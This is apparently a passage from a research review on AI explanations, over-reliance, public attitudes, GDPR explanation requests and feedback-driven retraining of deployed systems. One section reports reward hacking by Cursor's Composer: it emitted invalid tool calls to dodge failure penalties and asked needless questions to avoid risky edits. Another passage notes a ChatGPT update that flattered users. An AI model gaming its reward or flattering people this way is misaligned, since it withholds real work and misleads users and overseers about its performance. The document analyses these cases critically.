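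The logic questions are closest to what a chatbot user faces. The researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, in the same tone and at the same length, so participants read a reasonable-sounding case for the AI's answer even when that answer was wrong.

People felt that the better explanations helped. These explanations showed the expert's highlights and added the second choice when the AI was unsure. On the beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw them called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. The figures were 65% and 49% for the book reviews, and 63% and 45% for the logic questions. Yet the people who saw the explanations were not significantly more accurate, so a company that relied on such ratings could overestimate how well its explanations worked.

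### What the combined results add

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences in performance with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by how much individual scores vary. People with AI help did considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI explained its output had no significant effect on either comparison.

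Vaccaro and colleagues go a little far in suggesting that researchers might therefore pay less attention to explanations. They compared results with and without explanations across experiments that also differed in task, system and participants. An average near zero could also result from some explanations helping and others doing harm. They suspected that the effect of explanations depends on such conditions but had too few studies to test this.

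For their newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find, read and code the studies, this time only those on generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Unlike in the earlier analysis, people gained more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

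The paper presents this finding as exploratory and reports hand checks of only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Even if the finding holds, it may not show that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. The paper reports an improvement over people working alone, but no corresponding improvement over the better of the person and the AI. Explanations would produce this pattern if they made people follow a more accurate AI more often, and the AI alone was better than people alone on decision tasks in this collection.

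### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Accepting AI advice is often a sensible way to save effort, even though over-reliance can look like laziness. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argues that people decide strategically whether to engage with an explanation, and that explanations reduce over-reliance under some conditions.

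The argument starts from what a person can do with advice. She can accept it, which takes almost no effort but leaves her with any mistake in it. She can do the task herself, which may be a lot of work. Or she can use the explanation to check the advice. She will do this only if the likely benefit is worth the effort. One simple way to write the condition is

$$p\cdot q\cdot B > C$$

where *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong, *q* is the chance that she would catch and correct the mistake by checking, *B* is what a correct answer is worth to her, and *C* is the effort of checking.

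In an example with invented numbers, the advice is wrong one time in five, a check catches 90% of the mistakes, and a correct answer is worth 10 units. Checking gains the user 1.8 units on average. Doing the whole task herself would catch every mistake and gain her 2.

- If the task costs 5 units of effort and checking the explanation costs 1, she checks. Without the explanation she would have accepted the advice, so it has reduced her over-reliance.
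- If the explanation is as hard to check as the task is to do, she accepts the advice, and the explanation makes no difference.
- If the task costs only half a unit, she does it herself and doesn't need the explanation.
- If a correct answer is worth 50 units, even a difficult explanation is worth checking, and so is doing the task.

Vasconcelos tested the account in five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how difficult the maze and the explanation were, and on how much money was at stake. The fifth study adapted a method from psychology that puts a price on mental effort, and used it to measure how much different explanations were worth to people.

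A maze fits this account because checking that a marked route crosses no walls is much quicker than finding the route. The check works even if the explanation doesn't faithfully show how the AI found the route. But a perfectly faithful list of the factors behind a wrong answer about two medicines would not protect users who don't know enough pharmacology to judge those factors.

The account also makes sense of the results that seemed to count against explanations. Bansal's participants took about 17 seconds over a review, and they had to read the rest of it to find out whether the highlighted words were misleading, which was the task itself. In the flat-price experiments, the note about the unusual flat made the model's mistake much easier to notice. But this interpretation was made after the fact. Neither experiment measured the effort of checking, and without that measurement almost any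 failure could be blamed on an explanation that took too much work to check.

It also leaves out the user's estimate of how often the system is wrong, which she needs to decide whether checking is worthwhile. This matters for chatbots because their fluent reasons may lower her estimate, and then she checks less even if checking is easy.

In their review, Raees and Papangelis list several measures that have improved reliance by getting people to think for themselves. One is cognitive forcing, which makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. They list explanations that highlighted important inputs or showed similar examples among the measures that had no effect. This fits the cost account fairly well, since neither kind of explanation necessarily makes it easier to tell whether the AI's answer is right.

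### Sources and evidence

Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together can often check the answer most easily against a source. They can read a passage from the patient leaflet in a minute, but they might need a pharmacist to assess the chatbot's own reasons.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kim and colleagues (2025) found less over-reliance on a language model's answers when the answers listed sources. But participants clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time, so the mere presence of respectable links may explain much of the reduction. Those links were real and the researchers had vetted them, while chatbots sometimes invent references.

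Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach. Each of 208 people recruited online saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, along with a language model's verdict, true or false, and how certain it was. Participants could open two extracts that the model had used by clicking in the same window. One group read an explanation of the verdict. Another read an explanation of the model's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the extracts. The third read only a restatement, such as that the system had judged the claim false with 31% certainty. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

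| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | Restatement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was correct | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |
| Decisions in which they said they used the explanation | 61.4% | 59.5% | 34.4% |
| Usefulness of the explanation (1–7) | 5.12 | 4.98 | 4.70 |

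The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect of explanations on reliance, but it could have missed a small one.

People who got an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence. The explanations probably caused this, because the researchers assigned the groups at random. Checking less did no measurable harm here, perhaps because the explanations quoted the extracts and most people opened at least one extract. It could do harm if an explanation misrepresented its source.

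The restatement gave no reasons, yet participants said they had used it in about a third of their decisions and rated it 4.70 out of 7 for usefulness. Explaining the verdict raised the rating by less than half a point. Participants may have been rating the certainty score, in which case a usefulness rating doesn't measure the quality of the reasons.

Across all three groups, 64% of participants opened both extracts for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants checked far more than in the experiments with links, which supports the idea that people will check if it takes little effort, though the tasks differed in other ways. Participants also read in the instructions that the evidence was reasonably reliable, which gave them more reason to read it.

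People who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more (*r* = 0.26) and the evidence less (*r* = −0.29). Both correlations are weak, and neither establishes cause. Distrust may lead people to check, as it did for the participant who wrote "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", or people may lose trust after checking and finding mistakes.

One set of figures in the paper can't be right as printed. Trust correlates positively with following the system's verdicts across all participants (*r* = 0.43), but negatively within each of the three groups. The groups had nearly the same average trust, so negative correlations within them could hardly combine into a clearly positive one overall. The negative figures may instead be correlations between trust and the use of evidence.

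Sun, who worked on the experiment, later found that people accepted the system's verdict in 50% of the decisions where they said they had used the evidence, and in 64% of those where they hadn't. They were also slightly more confident in their decisions when they used the evidence. But half the verdicts were correct, so accepting fewer of them doesn't necessarily mean people judged better.

The researchers left out the names of the sources so that familiarity wouldn't influence participants. Participants wanted the names and looked for other signs of quality, and some treated statistics as a reason to believe an extract. Making evidence easy to reach therefore doesn't ensure that lay readers can judge its quality.

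### Saying "I'm not sure"

A chatbot can also express uncertainty in words. In a 2024 experiment, Kim and colleagues had a language model begin some answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." Warren and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that such phrases reduce over-reliance. But a study reviewed by Raees and Papangelis found that showing the AI's uncertainty did not affect whether people relied on the AI appropriately.

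These results can both be true, because the value of a warning depends on when it appears. Readers who heed a system's hedges will avoid many of its mistakes if it hedges mostly when it is wrong, but they will reject correct and wrong answers alike if it hedges at random. In Warren's study, hedged verdicts were no more likely to be wrong, since the researchers had balanced the claims so that the system was right equally often at high and low certainty. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the others. Relying more on confident verdicts would usually be reasonable outside the laboratory, but only if the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

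Explaining the uncertainty didn't help either. Some participants found these explanations contradictory and confused. Even the plain score is hard to interpret, because a lay reader could easily take a verdict of "false" with 31% certainty to mean that the claim is probably true.

Warren's explanations were two or three numbered paragraphs, and participants couldn't ask follow-up questions. A displayed chain of thought can be far longer. If people don't check explanations when checking takes too much effort, few users would check one that long, though they might still take its length as a sign of careful work.

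### Little at stake, and nothing to contest

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay users or crowdworkers. Their lack of expertise makes them suitable for studying lay users, but they have little reason to care about the answer. Bansal's participants earned five cents for each correct answer on the reviews, plus a bonus of up to a dollar for high accuracy. Someone who caught all eight of the AI's mistakes in 50 reviews would have earned $1.40 more than someone who always followed the AI, or about three cents more per review. In the first two experiments on apartment prices, participants got $2.50 however well they did.

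The cost account predicts that people check more when more is at stake, so these experiments may exaggerate how readily a patient would accept a wrong answer about her medicines. *AutoAnalysis* offers some support, since crowdworkers benefited less from AI help than other participants did. But crowdworkers know that researchers are watching their work, and many have just read instructions to evaluate the AI, while a tired person using a chatbot at night has no such prompt. In Kim's 2024 experiment, only about 7% clicked on the links even though the questions were about health, but those participants weren't asking about their own health.

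Most of these experiments also last less than an hour, so they can't show whether people learn over weeks which explanations to believe, or stop reading them. Seven of the 22 studies used a simulated AI, which gives researchers control over its mistakes but may make those mistakes unlike a real system's.

The most serious gap is that none of the 22 experiments tests people in CK's position. In all of them, the participant receives advice and makes the final decision. Someone else had already decided CK's case, and she needed to find out whether the decision was wrong and what to say against it. A persuasive explanation might also affect her differently. While a crowdworker who believes a bad reason picks the wrong answer, a refused applicant may never complain.

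An experiment on contesting decisions would have to measure whether explanations help people find and dispute errors. Researchers could give participants a refusal and a file, plant an error in some of the files, and vary the explanation. They would then count how many people with a faulty file found the error and disputed it, and how many with a correct file made a hopeless appeal. A counterfactual about income might do well in an ordinary test of usefulness but badly in this one, because it wouldn't lead anyone to the error in the file.

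## Surveys and field checks: what people want and what they receive

Most people say they want explanations of automated decisions. Survey results differ on how much accuracy people would give up to get them, largely because researchers ask the question in different ways. People who ask a firm for an explanation often get a list of the kinds of data it uses, with little about how the data affected their own result.

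### What people say they want

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and the UK. In the first, 170 people rated how important it was for each of twenty AI systems to be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The median rating on a five-point scale was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Whether the system decided or only advised a human made no significant difference to the ratings, although the GDPR right to an explanation depends on that distinction.

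Representative samples in both countries gave average ratings of about 3.7. When the researchers varied the details of five cases, such as allocating vaccines or hiring staff, people cared more about explanations if the stakes were high or resources were scarce.

The researchers then asked participants to choose a point on a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. In the largest study, with 1,344 Americans, the average answer leaned towards accuracy. It leaned slightly further when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions under which people had most wanted explanations.

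The lean was modest. Judging by the reported statistics, the average was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, and the effects of stakes and scarcity were tiny. The slider was also biased towards accuracy, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless however well someone explains it. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes may also have made it sound more attractive.

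The UK public seems to have given the opposite answer in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), which surveyed 3,513 people with the Alan Turing Institute in late 2024. Interviewers told people that organisations often use AI to make decisions faster and more accurately than humans can, but that it may not always be possible to explain those decisions. Only 8% then said accuracy mattered more than an explanation, while 62% thought decisions should always come with an explanation.

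But 37% said that humans, not computers, should make these decisions. The three figures add up to 107%, so the 62% probably includes the 37%. That would leave about 25% who accepted decisions by a machine but always wanted an explanation. People who reject automated decisions haven't said which of two machines they would prefer. People aged 55 and over were the most likely to want humans to decide. Among those under 35, the most popular answer was that an explanation should sometimes be given even if it reduces accuracy.

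In the same survey, 61% said that information about how AI systems had made decisions about them would make them more comfortable with AI, and 65% said the same of an appeals procedure. These answers are good evidence that people want both, but not that the information would help anyone win an appeal. In the experiments described earlier, people often rated explanations as useful without making better decisions.

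### What two citizens' juries chose

People answer most surveys in seconds. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, studied two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry, whose members spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing the question. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the English population. They voted on three systems in each of four scenarios:

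| Scenario | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Predicting reoffending | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors gave several reasons for this pattern. They thought a rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time, and they cared less about accuracy in hiring because they doubted that there was a single best person for a job. They also worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice. For a stroke, they wanted fast and correct treatment, and noted that doctors don't usually explain how they reached a diagnosis. High stakes alone can't account for the pattern, since a wrong prediction about reoffending can also ruin a life.

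In the kidney scenario, one group reasoned that "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". That is true for the patient who gets the kidney, but a patient whom the system repeatedly passes over is closer to CK's position and might well want to know why. One juror did point out that the data would favour people who were already relatively healthy.

The witnesses may have influenced the votes too. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a kidney patient and someone who supported stroke patients, but in the others they heard from professionals such as recruitment staff rather than from people the systems had rejected. The juries also differed on recruitment. Coventry gave 14 of its 18 votes to the middle option, while Manchester split evenly between all three. With so few jurors, the percentages are weak evidence of national opinion, but the gap between the health scenarios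 and the others is too wide to dismiss. The national survey found a similar difference, with 54% worried about a lack of transparency when AI assesses loan repayment, compared with 41% when it assesses cancer risk.

Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the physicians were not asked to give up any accuracy for it.

### Whether the trade-off is real

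The jurors chose between imaginary systems. The organisers set the accuracy levels to offer clear choices, not to match real performance. Van der Veer and colleagues say they assumed the trade-off, and they accept that a simple model sometimes does as well as a complex one, as Rudin has argued.

The trade-off between accuracy and explanation is probably realistic for a stroke system that reads brain scans, but less so for recruitment and reoffending systems, which often work from a list of facts about a person, as credit scoring does. If so, the jurors who chose the fully explained system for reoffending were willing to accept a loss of accuracy that a real police force might not face. Explaining kidney matching may also reduce accuracy only a little, although 33 of the 36 jurors gave up the explanation.

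Organisations can also exaggerate how opaque their systems are. Nussberger and colleagues describe a hospital Covid-19 vaccine scheme that put administrators ahead of frontline staff. Officials blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that someone had written by hand.

A survey that asks only about the machine's accuracy also leaves out what happens after the decision. Suppose an opaque model makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 loan decisions and a readable one makes 110. If explanations help 20 wrongly refused applicants overturn their refusals, only 90 of the readable model's mistakes remain. Appeals could also add mistakes, if reviewers gave loans to people who couldn't repay them.

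### What 26 insurers sent back

Dexe, Franke and colleagues (2022) studied the explanations people receive in *Explaining automated decision-making*. They recruited customers of 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, and each customer asked their own insurer how it set the price of their home insurance. The request cited Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR and allowed the insurer to answer with either a formula or a description. The insurers didn't know they were part of a study, so they presumably replied as they would to any well-informed customer.

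Two insurers never replied, and three replied without naming any factor that affected the price. The other 21 named at least one, such as the customer's address or age, but the researchers recorded only four as explaining how any factor affected the price. One of these, a Danish firm, said it charged less in neighbourhoods with few burglaries. Another Danish insurer listed the customer's own details, including two people in the household and a hard roof, and gave the exact price reductions.

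Several firms denied that the right applied. One Finnish insurer argued that a price is an offer, not a decision, and another said that an employee made the final decision. Others refused to give details because their pricing was a business secret. Replies took from two hours to two and a half months.

In a reply that Dexe and colleagues present as representative, one Swedish insurer said that it used all the data it had access to, such as where the customer lived, their household size and age, how long they had been insured with the firm and how many claims they had made. It also used information about other customers, such as the number of claims from a particular area. It explained that insurance spreads risk across a group and that it tried to set fair prices. It would not disclose its formulas and said that it had no obligation to.

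This reply is easy to read, but it falls short of the standard the Court of Justice later set in *Dun & Bradstreet*, which requires a firm to explain how it actually used the person's data. This customer couldn't tell which facts the firm held about them, whether each one raised or lowered the price, or what would have changed the price. The firm could have sent the same letter to every customer, and it could no longer justify that just by citing a business secret.

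To come closer to the court's standard, the firm might reply that the basic price was 2,000 kronor, that it added 300 for burglaries in the area and 200 for a water-damage claim last year, and that it took off 150 for six years as a customer. A customer who had never made a water-damage claim would then know what to dispute.

The comparison is a little unfair to the insurers, who wrote their replies between 2018 and 2021, years before the ruling. The price of home insurance may also not affect people significantly enough for the GDPR duty to apply, so a poor reply is not necessarily illegal.

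The study also can't give a national or European rate. Even if the 26 insurers had been a random sample, two missing replies would be compatible with a true non-response rate of anything from about 1% to 25%. The sample wasn't random, since the researchers mostly found the customers among colleagues and acquaintances. *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance* (Dexe, Ledendal and Franke, 2020) provides the Swedish results, which are the most complete and cover seven firms with 90–95% of the country's home insurance market. But each insurer received only one request, so even in Sweden another employee at the same firm might have written a different letter.

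Dexe and colleagues report a similar result from Sørum and Presthus, who approached 15 consumer companies in 2020 and got no explanation of algorithms or automated decisions from any of them. When companies do give reasons, researchers who have only the letters can't tell whether those reasons are true.

### What a good request and a good answer contain

Austria's social affairs ministry commissioned two manuals on Article 86 of the AI Act, one for each side of this exchange. The consumer manual, the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), includes a model letter. The consumer identifies the decision and its date, explains how it affects her, and then asks specific questions:

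- How, and how much, did the AI system contribute to the decision?
- What were the main reasons, including the data and any earlier decisions, such as a credit score, that fed into it?
- How did the firm weight the criteria, and why?
- Did a person review the result and, if so, who was it and what did they do?

These questions are more demanding than the insurance customers' general request, and if a firm ignores one of them, the omission is easy to see. The manual recommends claiming the GDPR right at the same time, which makes it harder for a firm to avoid the request by saying that an employee made the final decision.

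The business manual of the same title contains a matching reply. In it, the firm describes what the system did, rates its influence on the decision as high, medium or low, lists the data and criteria, explains their weighting, and describes the likely consequences for the person. The manual also recommends naming whoever reviewed the result and telling the person how to complain. If the right doesn't apply, the firm should explain why in writing. It should normally answer within a month and free of charge.

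The manual also addresses whom to ask, a problem CK would have had. It classes the credit agency that computes a score as a deployer, so the right probably applies against the agency as well as the company that turned the customer away. That reading is uncertain, so it is safest to write to both.

Much of this goes beyond the wording of Article 86, which mentions neither weightings nor a one-month deadline. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center says that courts and legislators might not adopt its recommendations, and that breaching Article 86 carries no direct penalty. It also warns that firms often fail to answer requests for information or answer them inadequately, so a better template may not be enough.

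Even a firm that follows the template can give a misleading answer, because the template has a space for the weight of each criterion but none for the method that produced the weights. If its AI model is complicated, the firm could use SHAP and choose a reference person who makes an awkward factor disappear from the explanation, as the imaginary lender did. The consumer manual advises people to ask again if anything is unclear, and they could usefully ask which method the firm used and whom it compared them with.

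## Developers' reports: how feedback changes a deployed system

Feedback on a chatbot or a coding assistant can change the product itself, whereas an insurer's pricing stays the same when it answers a customer's letter. Most of what is publicly known about how feedback changes these AI products comes from the companies that develop them.

### Four routes from the user to the system

Suppose the woman who asked about her two medicines presses thumbs-down, or tells the chatbot that its answer was too vague. Her feedback could take any of these routes:

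| Route | What changes | How fast | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's parameters | Hours to months | Everyone who uses the model |
| A/B test | Which version the company offers | Often days or weeks | A random share of users, then everyone |
| Memory | Stored text about one user | By the next conversation | That user |
| Human review | Rules, filters, tests or training data | Whenever someone reads the complaint and acts on it | Usually everyone |

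As Jain notes in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), most providers release a new model only every few months. But Jain's employer, the code editor company Cursor, retrains one of its models several times a day.

In an A/B test, a company uses feedback only to choose between finished versions of a system. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) describes a test of a property-search chatbot. The test ran from 7 April to 8 May 2026 and covered more than 200,000 logged recommendations. The company counted clicks and the property visits that people scheduled through the chatbot. Scheduled visits rose by 4.8% with the new version.

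Memory adds stored text to the model's input without changing its parameters. If the woman has asked the chatbot to remember that she takes a blood thinner, the model receives that note with her next question about painkillers. Other users' answers don't change. If she got the name of the drug wrong, the mistake stays in her notes until she corrects it.

Human review is the only route by which someone may work out why a user was unhappy. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether the answers were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. Google then uses these suggestions to improve its models, so a complaint that first goes to a human reader can still end up in training.

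### Turning comparisons into a reward

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, an approach that *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) credits to Christiano and colleagues.

Imagine that ten raters compare two answers to the question about medicines. Eight prefer answer A, which is reassuring, and two prefer answer B, which recommends asking a pharmacist. The reward model must give each answer a score *r*. The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way to turn paired comparisons into a ranking, links the scores to the raters' choices:

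$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1.39 gives the 80% in this example. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

The developer can also use the formula to predict choices that nobody has made. If three raters in four prefer B to a third answer, C, the gap between B and C is 1.10. The gap between A and C is then 2.49, and the formula predicts that about 92% of raters would prefer A to C.

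In practice, the reward model is itself a neural network that reads the question and the answer and outputs the score. Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *The Real, the Better*, trained one for the Chinese search company Baidu by minimising

$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

where *w* is the answer the annotator preferred and *l* is the other one. This penalty is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Reducing it over many comparisons pushes up the scores of answers that resemble the winners.

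The developer then adjusts the language model to write high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without this penalty, the language model could drift towards text unlike anything the raters compared, where the scores would be unreliable.

### Learning from single votes

Chatbot users usually see one answer, which they may vote on, and rarely compare two. Jiang and colleagues point out that search engines have the same difficulty, because they may get only one chance to answer a query that nobody will type again.

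Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) in 2024 for data like this. It needs no pairs and no separate reward model. Let ρ be the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become since training began, and let *z* be a reference point, an estimate of how far the model has moved on average. Leaving out some weights, training tries to increase

$$v=\begin{cases}\sigma(\beta(\rho-z)) & \text{after a thumbs-up}\\ \sigma(\beta(z-\rho)) & \text{after a thumbs-down}\end{cases}$$

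where β controls how sharply the value responds. A thumbs-up therefore makes the answer more probable relative to the reference point, and a thumbs-down makes it less probable.

The curve σ is steepest at zero, where its slope is 0.25, and flattens at both ends. At four, its slope is about 0.018, so another thumbs-up does little to raise the probability of an answer that has already become much more probable. This keeps popular answers from dominating the training. The developer can use the omitted weights to compensate when one kind of vote is much rarer than the other.

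KTO solves the problem of missing pairs, but the few people who vote may still differ from those who don't.

### Cursor Tab and the 25% threshold

A company can also learn from what people do instead of their votes. Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer presses Tab to accept. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a lot of data on which suggestions programmers accept.

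Too many bad suggestions interrupt people's work, and one solution is a separate filter. According to Jain, the programmer Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that Cursor's rival GitHub Copilot calculated a score from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead used a reward to train the Tab model itself to withhold bad suggestions.

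Jain illustrates the idea with a simplified reward of +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

With *p* = 0.2, the average reward for showing the suggestion is −0.05, so showing nothing is better. With *p* = 0.4, the average is +0.15. Showing a suggestion is therefore better than showing nothing only if its chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible edits elsewhere in the code.

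To increase the average reward *J*, Cursor uses a policy gradient, which fits on one line:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\cdot R(s,a)\bigr]$$

Here *s* is the current state of the code, *a* is the model's action, π is the probability the model gives that action, *R* is the reward and θ is the set of parameters. The company lets the model act with some randomness and watches how users respond. It then changes the parameters to make rewarded actions more likely and penalised ones less likely, in proportion to the reward.

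The formula works only for actions chosen by the current model. After each update, the old data come from a slightly different model, so Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect new responses. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

Jain reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Assuming programmers worked at the same pace, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, programmers who had accepted 300 of 1,000 suggestions would now accept about 303 of 790. The benefit would be roughly 210 fewer interruptions, which is real but smaller than "28% higher" might suggest. Jain gives no sample size or starting acceptance rate.

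### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, another Cursor model, carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Developers usually train such models in simulated environments. But Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post, that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on real use.

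Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Software in the editor records what people do, and Cursor converts this into rewards and calculates new parameters. It then tests the new version, including on its own CursorBench, to check that nothing important has got worse. If the results are good, it releases the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several versions in a day.

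In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, a dissatisfaction rate of 10% would have fallen to about 9.7%. Jackson and colleagues publish no margins of error. The first two measures also resemble the signals Cursor trains on, so they may have improved because training targeted them, whether or not the code got better.

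The feedback also arrives early, usually within an hour of a suggested edit, so it can't reflect a security hole that someone discovers a month later. A five-hour cycle leaves no time to test each version for a month before releasing the next. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to bring less frequent but clearer feedback, since the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

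### Two loopholes in the reward

Cursor deserves credit for also describing two cases in which training went wrong. Both are examples of reward hacking.

To run a command or read a file, Composer has to write a tool call in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. The training method is enough to explain this, though Jackson and colleagues call it deliberate. Penalties made failed attempts less likely, but nothing did the same for invalid calls, so their share grew. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

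The other case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so when an edit was risky, asking the user a question was safer. Some questions are useful because requests can be ambiguous, but the reward did nothing to discourage excessive ones. The share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

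Cursor Tab gets zero reward by design when it shows no suggestion, because a programmer who is typing doesn't need one. Giving zero reward for making no edit caused trouble in Composer, a product from the same company, because someone who has asked it to fix a bug does need an edit.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with among real users than in simulations. In a simulation, a cheating model gets a higher score, whereas people with work to do will notice that the work isn't getting done. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it must improve the model. This is true by definition, but it is unclear whether the reward does capture what users want. The claim that users will notice cheating is stronger for programming, where people can run the code, than for medical questions. The woman with two medicines may be pleased with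 a wrong answer and never find out that it was wrong. OpenAI's ChatGPT update of April 2025, which made the chatbot flatter its users, shows that user approval can be a misleading signal on a large scale.

### Likes and clicks at Baidu and Taobao

Baidu places an answer from a language model at the top of some search results. Jiang and colleagues trained a model with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 records, each containing a query, an answer and the users' behaviour. They combined four signals into one reward:

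$$\frac{\text{likes}-\text{dislikes}}{\text{page views}+\text{clicks}}$$

Jiang and colleagues compressed the counts and grouped them into levels before applying the formula, but raw numbers show how it works. An answer with 30 likes, 10 dislikes, 900 views and 100 clicks scores 0.02. With 600 clicks it would score only 0.013, even though they class clicks as a positive sign. The formula in effect measures approval per exposure, which is a design choice.

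Baidu tried two ways of using such data. The first was to train a classifier to predict users' behaviour and use it as the reward model. The second was to train two language models against each other. One model received a query and a description of the desired feedback, and generated an answer to match. The other was trained to classify whether the combination of query, answer and feedback came from real use, and the first model was rewarded when its combination was classified as real. Once the first model was deployed, Baidu could always prompt it for the answer that would get the best feedback.

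The results were mixed, and none of the judges were the people who had typed the queries. GPT-4, acting as a judge, found no statistically significant benefit from either method. Baidu's own annotators were more favourable to the second method. When the researchers added it to a model already trained on annotators' comparisons, the annotators preferred the new answers in 19% of cases and the old ones in 6%, with ties in the rest. The classifier lowered the annotators' satisfaction scores.

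*Towards AI Search Paradigm* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes the adversarial method as part of a new Baidu search system, which the company tested on 1% of its traffic. Users rephrased their queries 1.45% less often, and the number of daily active users rose by 1.85%. But the test compared the whole new system with the old search engine, and the new system also had several cooperating models that planned searches and gathered documents, so nobody can tell from this test how much the feedback contributed.

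The shopping site Taobao ran a cleaner comparison. *AIGQ* (2026) describes a model that suggests searches on the site's homepage and trains daily on click rates. In a ten-day A/B test, people clicked more when the daily updates were on. This isolates the effect of the updates, but measures it in clicks, which the updates rewarded. In a separate thirty-day test of the whole system, customers placed 10.31% more orders. That is good for Taobao, but it doesn't show whether customers were glad of their purchases.

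### When a better system gets a lower score

In the invented experiment on over-reliance, people followed more advice but made no better decisions. A company that measured only acceptance would have counted this as a success. Accepted code can likewise contain a bug, and an edit may stay in place because nobody has looked at it again.

Acceptance can also fall when a system improves. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) imagines 100 people who ask each of two models to draft a routine email. The company counts a success whenever someone copies the draft. People leave after an unusable draft and make another routine request after a merely usable one. After an excellent draft, they trust the model with something harder, such as a message about a disagreement at work.

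| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable drafts of routine emails | 90% | 90% |
| Excellent drafts of routine emails | 10% | 80% |
| Usable drafts of difficult emails | 30% | 70% |
| Second requests (routine / difficult) | 80 / 10 | 10 / 80 |
| Success on second requests | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Average success over both rounds | 86.7% | 81.1% |

The new model is at least as good at both kinds of email, yet it loses the A/B test because its users make harder requests. If it had received the old model's second requests, it would have succeeded on 87.8% of them, 4.4 percentage points more than the old model. The switch to harder requests lowers its success rate by 15.6 points.

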